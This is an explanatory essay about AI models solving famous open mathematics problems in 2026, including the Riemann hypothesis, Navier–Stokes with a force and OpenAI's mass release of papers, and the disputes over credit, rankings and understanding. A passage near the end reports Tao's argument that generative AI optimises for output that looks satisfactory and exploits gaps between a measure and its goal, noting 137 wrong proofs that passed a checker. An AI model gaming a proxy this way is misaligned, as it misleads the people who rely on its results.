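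OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, not including failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, as quoted in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Alpöge's repeat showed that Fable, an existing model, could have solved at least half of the problems if someone had asked it to. He gave it a generic prompt and no internet access. But he knew which problems to try, which OpenAI had found out by testing many. The two models produced essentially the same argument for only one of his five problems, Ehrhart's conjecture. The other four results gained a second proof, which doesn't change the answer but may make it easier to understand.

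The most important results in the list had no person's name attached. Gowers called the existence of non-sofic groups "one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory", according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Groups are structures that describe symmetry, and a sofic group is one that finite groups of rearrangements can approximate well. Mathematicians had proved several conjectures only for sofic groups. Those theorems would have covered all groups if every group were sofic, but mathematicians now know that some are not.

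Gowers also hadn't necessarily expected to see the Ramsey result in his lifetime. Suppose one draws a line between every two of *n* points and gives each line one of *k* colours. If *n* is large enough, some three lines must form a triangle of a single colour. The smallest such *n* is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. The new result is that, as *k* increases, this number eventually exceeds *c*ᵏ for any fixed *c*.

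Yuen's problem was about games in which two players answer a referee's questions without communicating, though they share entangled quantum particles. The aim was to find how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once, if they can't be sure of winning a single round. In 2016 he proved that it falls at least at a polynomial rate. OpenAI's proof starts from his paper and gets an exponential rate. Yuen wrote that he cared deeply about the answers to several of the ten questions, and wrote of the proof, "I don't understand it yet." He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach.

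### Two complaints about credit

In its first announcement, OpenAI said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists objected to this in two cases, and OpenAI later changed the wording, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected to OpenAI's sphere-packing paper. The best general method for proving upper limits on the density of a packing relies on finding a special kind of function, named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. The paper's first new idea, as OpenAI presented it, was to apply a tool called the Mellin transform to these functions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, points out that he and a co-author had used it prominently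 in a 2016 paper, which OpenAI didn't cite. When he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the 2016 paper was the first result.

Miller believes OpenAI's model had surely trained on his paper. The similarity can't prove this, but the omission is much harder to excuse than those in the early Erdős cases, where the older solution was often in a paper on another subject. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. On 16 August Miller wrote that the company had still not replied to him.

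The complaint about non-sofic groups was milder. The key step in the solution combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that these papers showed people had not been stuck. But he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the papers, and he blamed the company's publicity. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary".

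Both complaints affect how much of each proof was new, and so how much credit the model deserves for its ideas, but they don't change the answers. Miller was "deeply impressed" by the sphere-packing result but insisted that the true value of a breakthrough usually lies in its ideas and in other people absorbing them.

### Navier–Stokes, with a force

On 8 September OpenAI announced that a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The equations describe the velocity *u* and pressure *p* of a fluid such as water:

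∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

The term (*u*·∇)*u* represents the fluid carrying its own motion, which can squeeze that motion into ever smaller regions. The term *ν*Δ*u* represents viscosity, or internal friction, which smooths the motion out, and *f* is an outside force. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down after a finite time.

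The institute accepts several kinds of answer, including a proof that flows with no outside force always stay smooth and a construction of a flow that breaks down, for which a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's model constructed a breakdown with a force. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that this leaves open the better-known question of what happens without one. The institute's wording was deliberate, unlike the misprints on Bloom's list, so the model did answer the official question. But anyone who builds such an example also designs the force, so the answer is less informative about what a fluid does by itself.

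About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at the same time and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They reached a solution 88 hours after the experiment began, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. The 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

The mathematician Melissa Lee, in an article republished by ACS (2026), writes that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who had been working on closely related equations, put the computing cost at about $15 million. If the estimate is right, OpenAI spent 15 times the prize money and 7,500 times what it quoted for finding the ten August solutions.

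### The race with Anthropic

OpenAI says it started because it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It then set its new model to work on all those that remained. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI believed Anthropic had solved at least one. The rumours turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had in fact constructed a breakdown for the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity), again with a smooth force. Computational Complexity (2026) explains that they had built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

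Buckmaster published the pair's work a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. He said he had put drafts into Codex and asked whether the new model had trained on them. OpenAI first told him the model did not "look up" user data, and he said he got no immediate answer about training. After investigating, the company said his Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. It also said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work.

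Accounts of Buckmaster's allegation against OpenAI differ. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reported that he accused the company of seizing on the problem and copying the pair's unusual approach. Awan quotes him as writing, "I do not know what their model did, or how", and finds no basis in the available evidence for the claim that OpenAI copied or trained on the work. Buckmaster separately alleged that Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

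Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was useful, since a company deciding where to spend millions of dollars learns a lot from hearing that a famous problem has just been solved, even if it hasn't. OpenAI says it chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because its own model had succeeded with an Euler problem, on which about 100 agents had worked for some 50 hours. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. It got little attention because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

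### Why the answer to Riemann was worth having

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the function ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is ½.

These zeros control how regularly the primes occur. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in every log *x* is prime, and adding up these proportions gives an estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for a million must be below 550, and for every *x* it is at most about √*x* log *x*.

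Almost everyone already believed this, but the proof was valuable because mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Many of them assume a generalised version, which covers the functions used to study, for example, the primes that end in 7. Alpöge's proof covers that version too, so those theorems stopped depending on an unproved assumption the day it appeared, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

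One such theorem is about testing whether a number is prime. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test that is certain to be right if the generalised hypothesis holds. Eric Bach later showed that the test needs only a short calculation for each whole number up to 2(log *n*)². For a number *n* with 100 digits, that means about 106,000 calculations. Miller's test is now guaranteed to be right, but the practical gain is small, because programmers already used a randomised version with a negligible chance of error, and a slower test that needs no unproved assumption has existed since 2002.

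Some theorems still depend on unproved cases of the Riemann hypothesis. One concerns repeating decimals such as 1/7, which repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle, provided the Riemann hypothesis also holds for functions attached to certain larger number systems. Alpöge's proof does not cover these functions, though he expects his method to extend further.

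### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

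At that point the answer was known, but almost nobody understood why it was true. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later admitted was a joke. He wrote that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

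Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. To count certain points, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each one. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for *m* of them, there can be at most *d*/*m* points.

Stepanov used derivatives to produce the repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition. Claude's contribution included the length of the chain, which is √*X* steps for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. The argument then builds objects that must be divisible by a large number but can't be very large themselves, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on the explanations that followed. These requirements conflict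 because a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size.

Within ten days, people using AI had produced several versions that were shorter or easier to follow.

| Version | Length | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge, 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Lean |
| Michael Rubinstein, second draft, 22 November | 265 pages | Prose, incomplete |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Lean, arranged for readability |
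| Sernau and colleagues, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Lean, compact |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | Prose |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | Prose |

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also checked the compact version and found no errors. It is 99.6% shorter than the original, so nearly all of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary, and their number doesn't show how deep the argument is. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cautions that shorter code isn't necessarily easy to understand. Rubinstein sets out the main argument in 15 steps, but his draft does not yet prove all the intermediate results in a form people can easily follow.

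Terence Tao had said in March that people prize problems like this partly because they are fairly sure a solution will need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* said it was too early to tell whether Alpöge's proof provides either. One early sign that it might came on 29 November, when the company Axiom Math extended the method to the functions attached to two families of larger number systems, in a Lean proof that takes three outside theorems as given.

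A second proof may be coming. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. If the proof works, it won't change the answer, but mathematicians will still want to read it.

The Riemann hypothesis is also better evidence about AI than most of the earlier cases, because people had named it as a test decades in advance. thezvi observes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that one could previously suspect AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it.

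Two weeks later, in papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean. Despite the similar name, this is a different problem from the original Poincaré conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem about three-dimensional spaces, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

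### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter. Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems and could help people study mathematics, but they object to companies using the problems as a benchmark. They write that famous problems have served as "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians measure how well they understand a subject. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insights. The mathematical community then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it was fit for a student's textbook.

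The signatories see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that companies producing verdicts of true or false faster and faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. Rushed announcements, they argue, leave no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work, and students lose problems that would have trained them. In their view, ideas found by AI become "fully alive" only if mathematicians are willing to develop them. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared the companies' approach to airlifting somebody to the summit of Everest.

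Collas (2026) had made the point even more strongly a month earlier in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He described human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue.

Mathematicians chose these problems themselves. The Clay Institute picked its seven as the hardest and most important, and offered $1 million for each solution. For over 150 years, people who worked on the Riemann hypothesis said they wanted to know whether it was true, and many proved theorems that assumed it was. It is hard for mathematicians to say they want a problem solved more than any other and then describe its solution as a threat.

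Gowers, a Fields medallist who declined to sign the letter, makes a related argument. He says some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He worries that the letter treats the first attitude as the right one. (OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him.) The mathematician M. Levent Doğan adds, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities asked for.

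The reply is convincing about answers, and the Riemann hypothesis is its best case. It is weaker about proofs, because people chose the famous problems partly because they expected that anyone who solved them would learn something. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences made this explicit when it selected its *23 Mathematical Challenges*, favouring problems that would be fruitful to investigate even if nobody ever solved them. The Clay Institute's rules also require more than a correct answer, since it pays only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

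Yuen had always meant to return to quantum parallel repetition, and a month before OpenAI's announcement he had tried GPT-5.5 on it without much success. But he also wrote that he would not trade away the couple of years he had spent on the subject as a graduate student, when he learned that he could solve hard problems.

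## Hundreds of solved problems at once: OpenAI's October 2026 release and the arXiv count

On the night of 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The papers covered 372 problems or groups of related problems, from nearly every area of mathematics. When AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, nine mathematicians could study the proof and explain its importance. Nobody could do this for 372 results at once, so most early accounts relied on totals, such as how many problems the model had solved and how many were famous.

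In late 2025, Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years. He thought this would "initially seem quite impressive" and that a few of the conjectures might be high-profile.

### What the figures count

OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 "families". A family can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of families is therefore a better guide than the number of papers is to the number of problems. Most of the figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which summarised OpenAI's repository four days after the release.

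| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model |
| 722, then 719 | Papers, before and after three withdrawals |
| 372 | Families of related results |
| 63% (about 234) | Families whose problem the model fully solved |
| 27% (about 100) | Families that settle only special cases |
| 42% (about 156) | Families with a complete Lean proof |
| 21% (78) | Families whose result is a counterexample |
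| 10 | Families with a summary of the model's reasoning |

News reports gave other numbers for the Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code on 8 October, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) counted about 300 proofs on 18 October. OpenAI kept adding Lean proofs after the release, which may explain part of the difference. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had formalised "many" of the proofs. The 42% refers to main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

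On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error in one proof and revised 14 others. None of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics. They also point out that nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

The paper and the Lean code can also contain different proofs. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found this in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but the computer didn't check the argument in the paper.

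The model's published results cover 9% of the problems (372 of 4,000), or 6% counting only full solutions, but its success rate may be higher. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too. OpenAI also didn't list the problems the model failed to solve, so nobody can tell whether the ones it solved were easier than the rest.

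The cost is also uncertain because it depends on how much computing the failed attempts used. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much, the cost per published family was nearly eleven times higher.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI had consulted a new advisory group of nine mathematicians, attached to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, about how to release the papers. The group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, and to avoid turning results into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI didn't name the model or give computing times for individual problems, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only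 ten families. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the group stressed its advice was not an endorsement of the results.

OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had defended GPT-5's literature search a year earlier, advised people to treat this claim as unverified until they could use the model themselves, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The number of attempts matters for judging the model, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

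In an earlier test, specialists in algebraic combinatorics accepted ten of OpenAI's 21 proposed solutions as genuine solutions to the problems they had set. For *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), they had compiled open problems that were important to their field and that they expected AI to fail on. GPT-6 Astra solved none of them with two hours for each. OpenAI then used internal models to produce the 21 proposed solutions. The specialists identify only one of the 21 as part of the October release, so these results don't give an error rate for the release. They also found the write-ups so poor that understanding and rewriting them took substantial work.

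### Three of the strongest results

Six weeks before Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie in the strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that their real part is always ½. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. Mathematicians could previously rule out only a sliver at each edge that narrows further up the strip.

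It follows that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is at most about *x*^(7/8). Nobody had proved a bound with any fixed power below 1 before. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, wrote that the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for mistranslation.

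Alpöge's proof replaced 7/8 with ½ on 20 November, so the 7/8 result was the best available for only 45 days. Its lasting value will depend on the method. Leech and colleagues report that the paper contains a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes) and a way to combine two existing methods.

A second result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists, but the same question for fractions was still open. The obvious plan was to find equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, because a procedure for fractions would then work for whole numbers too, which is impossible. Nobody could find such equations, and OpenAI's model proved without them that there is no procedure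 for fractions either. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so counting the three as separate solved problems overstates how independent they are.

The model also found a way to multiply square matrices (tables of numbers) that is faster in principle. With the method students learn, the work grows as *n*³ for tables with *n* rows. The model lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling *n* now multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with about 5.2 under the old record and 8 with the method students learn. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which beat the world record by more than half a metre. According to the AI commentator thezvi (2026), matrix multiplication accounts for most of the world's computing, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

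### Where the "top 500" came from

thezvi wrote that OpenAI had solved "90 of the top 500 open problems in all of math". Leech and colleagues gave the same number but described the 500 as "what AIs regard as" the top problems. Without that qualification, readers would naturally assume that mathematicians had chosen them. OpenAI's posts in October 2025 had changed in a similar way, when "listed as open" became "previously unsolved".

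The ranking comes from ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on new mathematics. According to its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems from a pool of 1,273, two at a time, and judge which is more important. They consider how much a solution would matter, how central the problem is to its field, how far it reaches into other fields, how famous it is and whether it has practical uses. A statistical model combines these judgements into one list. It gives full weight to judgements by OpenAI and Anthropic models, and weights of 0.95 and 0.90 to those by GLM and DeepSeek, two Chinese model families. ProofAtlas calls these weights modelling choices.

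Mathematicians take no part in these comparisons, and ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not "an expert consensus". Its 6 October edition lists a proposed solution under review for only six of the 500 problems, so the figure of 90 must come from a separate comparison with OpenAI's papers, perhaps using an earlier edition.

If the figure of 90 is roughly right, the model solved at least 18% of the top 500 problems, while the other published families make up only about 8% of the remaining problems. The problems solved in Google DeepMind's December 2025 sweep, by contrast, were mostly obscure. But part of this gap could exist because OpenAI left out results it thought insignificant.

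### AI models as judges of importance

Language models are trained on what people have written about mathematics, so they can probably identify the problems people discuss most. ProofAtlas's criteria include fame and recognition. The models have much less evidence about how useful an answer would be.

Using four families of models doesn't solve this, because they learned from much of the same text and probably share many of the same biases. ProofAtlas recalculated the ranking 1,000 times from random samples of the comparisons to see how much each problem's position moved. This test shows how consistent the judgements are, but if every model overrates problems with famous names, the ranking will be wrong in the same way each time.

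OpenAI's models also helped choose the problems that people then used to judge OpenAI. AI systems may tend to overrate precisely stated questions, which are also the ones they can work on. The models' role in the ranking isn't evidence of favouritism, since they had no obvious way to predict what an unreleased model would solve.

AI ratings of finished results can also come too early. On the day of the release, Will Depue asked GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank the mathematical discoveries of the previous three years. According to thezvi, 59% of Fable's top 100 came from OpenAI's release and 87% were by AI. Mathematicians had not yet had time to learn from most of these proofs, so the models were probably ranking the questions and the papers' descriptions of their own results.

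People's rankings are subjective too. Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024) describes how dozens of mathematicians met in 2023 to update Kirby's list of open problems in topology, the study of deformable shapes. Many older problems were still unsolved but had gone out of fashion. Maggie Miller, one of the list's 14 editors, said the editors wanted problems whose solutions could change the field.

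Topologists are also the people who would use the solutions. If they want an answer because their own work depends on it, that is part of what makes the problem important to topology. A language model can predict which answers they will want, but somebody still has to check the prediction with them. A simple test would have specialists compare a sample of pairs without seeing the models' choices.

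### What specialists recognised

Specialists' first reactions are better evidence than the ranking, because specialists could at least say whether they cared about the problems in their own fields. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected many of these reactions within three days. Xiaolei Wu looked at the group theory section and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Henry Wilton named three solved problems he cares about a lot and said there were at least ten more.

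Many people reacted with grief. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, according to Daily Maverick. Alain Valette had lost the questions that guided 46 years of his career. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. People had built their working lives around these questions, which nobody had done with the obscure Erdős problems that AI solved in 2025.

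Others were mainly impressed. Tim Santens had thought of a result like the one on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the model had used one of his tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, in solutions to two unrelated problems. He called both solutions deeply creative. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) suggested that 2026 was perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid.

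The critics mostly agreed that the problems mattered. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, about which groups fit inside certain groups that are simpler to describe, and his group had been making about one breakthrough a year. He compared them to archaeologists slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton until a company dynamited the site and handed them the bones. Tasmin Chu grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem. Wilton argued that mathematicians had given open problems their value by using them as long-term goals and measures of progress, and that OpenAI was destroying a shared resource for its own financial interests.

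Wu noticed that some people still claimed the solved problems in their fields were not so important. Such judgements are unreliable when people make them only after a machine has found the answer, and so is a company's praise for its own results. What specialists wrote about a problem before October 2026 is a better guide to its importance.

These early reactions are better evidence about the questions than about the proofs, which hardly anyone had read. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) began to look for new lemmas, constructions and other ideas that mathematicians could reuse. Xie covered 38 of the 372 families, and calls the judgements about novelty provisional and sometimes mixed.

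### The arXiv count

AI was also solving problems in large numbers outside the companies. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) studied all 32,944 mathematics papers that appeared between 1 March and 20 August 2026 on arXiv, the website where mathematicians usually post papers before publication. In 3,575 of them, authors disclosed using AI. In 1,712 of those, AI had made a substantive contribution, such as helping to construct or formalise a proof. The share of papers with a substantive AI contribution rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August.

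The 1,712 papers contained 717 records of named open problems.

| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved | 329 |
| Disproved | 181 |
| Partly resolved | 93 |
| Still open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

The first two rows add up to 510 problems labelled as fully resolved, or 71%. To assign the labels, Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra read each paper and fill in a questionnaire based on its authors' claims, without assessing the mathematics. They were still checking a sample by hand and warn against treating 510 as a definitive count of open problems solved by AI.

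For example, at least four entries in their list of the 50 oldest problems labelled as resolved add nothing to the number of open problems solved. The first entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Srinivasa Ramanujan proposed in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Another is a theorem that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s. The papers on these two theorems used Aristotle, which writes Lean, so they probably formalised known results. A third entry is the conjecture about primes and primitive sets. Lichtman had already proved it, and Alexeev and colleagues found a shorter proof. The sum-product conjecture appears twice, in two different papers.

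The word "named" is also used loosely. One entry in the same list, "Conjecture 1.2 Volume Growth", is a label from a paper, not a name that mathematicians would recognise.

### New and little-known questions

Jin and colleagues could date only 329 of the 717 problems, because the year was missing for the other 388. Of the dated problems, 92 were from before 2000 and 36 were from 2026, some of which were still open.

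The count gives a question from 2026 the same weight as one from 1966. Suppose a mathematician ends a paper with three conjectures and a colleague settles them with AI a month later. All three were open problems, but perhaps only because the mathematician ended the paper there. Nobody else had time to try them, so their being open is no evidence of difficulty or importance. They may still be important, though. First Proof's problems were also new, and the mathematicians who contributed them needed the answers for their own research.

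Such questions are plentiful. OpenConjecture, a dataset released by dlscience (2026), contains 890 conjectures from papers posted in about six weeks of February and March 2026. That rate would give more than 7,000 a year, about six times as many as Bloom's whole list contains. AI can also help to formulate problems, as it did in 146 of the papers that Jin and colleagues studied.

On 26 November an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where anyone can assign an AI agent to one of 57,410 open problems. Within days the site reported 2,616 solutions, seven times the number of families in OpenAI's release. Many of the problems came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, according to the Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. The site has separate categories for proofs awaiting review, results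 that were already known and correct answers to misstated questions.

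## How the signal loses value when solved problems become the target

In 1990, news of a solution to an open problem was a good reason to look more closely at the result. In November 2026, Left to Solve reported 2,616 solutions within days, too many for anyone to examine them all closely. AI's proofs had become more reliable over the previous year, and its best results were far more important, but the mere fact that a listed problem had been solved had become weaker evidence that the result mattered. How much weaker depends on how the solver came to work on that problem.

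### The cases side by side

"No figure" in the table means that there is no known count of the problems people tried in order to get the result.

| Case | Unsolved? | Intended question? | Had experts tried it? | Attempts disclosed? | Did others reuse the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's ten problems, October 2025 | No | Yes | Others had solved them | Later (nearly 700) | No new method |
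| Erdős 124, easy version | Apparently | Doubtful | Little sign of it | No figure | None known |
| Erdős 333 | No | Yes | Solved in 1977 | No figure | None known |
| Erdős 728 | Partly | Yes, once people had reconstructed it | Hardly | No figure | For two close relatives |
| Aletheia's four new answers | Apparently | Yes, two only in part | Few | Yes (700) | One led to a paper |
| Erdős 1196 | Yes | Yes | A few specialists | No figure | Yes |
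| Unit distance conjecture | Yes | Yes | For decades | No figure | Yes |
| Five FrontierMath Erdős problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | Yes | The official one | For decades | Partly | Too early |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Mostly, as far as anyone knows | Not fully checked | Varies | Total only | Too early |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Since 1859 | No figure | Yes |

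The mistakes about which problems were unsolved and what Erdős had meant to ask came early. The best-known later results don't have these mistakes, mainly because so many specialists knew the problems.

Hardly any result in the table has both a disclosed number of attempts and a method that others reused. The groups that counted their attempts were mostly running tests. A missing count matters more for judging the AI than for judging the mathematics. The unit distance disproof would be just as useful to geometers if OpenAI's model had first failed on 500 other problems, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do on request.

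On the day of an announcement, the best evidence of importance in the table is whether experts had tried the problem. Reuse is better evidence but comes later, though the wait can be short. People adapted the unit distance technique to disprove another major conjecture after one week, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

Jiang and colleagues recommend six kinds of evidence for judging claims about AI and mathematics. These include whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, how much computing and human help the work took, and whether outside experts find the result original and significant. They keep the six separate, so a computer-checked proof can't make up for a lack of novelty.

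### Why one goal could stand for the rest

Mathematicians have never had an official list of their goals, but in his August essay Tao suggests a partial one, which includes solving problems, developing theories, training students, sustaining a community and creating work of lasting beauty. He argues that in the past, progress towards one of these goals usually brought progress towards the others. Someone who solved a hard problem might invent a technique to do it. A community of researchers would form around the technique, teach it to students and write textbooks about it, and the resulting theory might be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy for their other goals.

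Tao thinks that if people optimise too hard for one goal, progress on it will stop bringing progress on the others. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this, for two reasons. The first is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. The second is that the AI industry has a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote.

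In *Math 2.0*, the slides for his October lecture, Tao (2026) explains that companies chose mathematics because a computer can check a proof, nobody needs a laboratory to produce one, and much of the research literature is available digitally. Few other subjects have all three advantages. He describes the result as a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which solving problems has become a misaligned proxy for more valuable long-term goals.

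The financial reason explains the recent cases better than the technical one. A model that optimises for appearances can write a convincing but wrong proof, and Aletheia's own checker accepted 137 of them. But a proof can't get past Lean by looking convincing. Once Lean has accepted a proof of a faithful statement, the remaining question is whether anybody understands it. Models can produce proofs that nobody understands just by solving problems faster than people can read the solutions, even if they have no talent for exploiting measures.

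Tao's historical claim is plausible, but he gives examples and no measurements. The goals sometimes came apart even when people did all the work.

### How Thurston emptied a field

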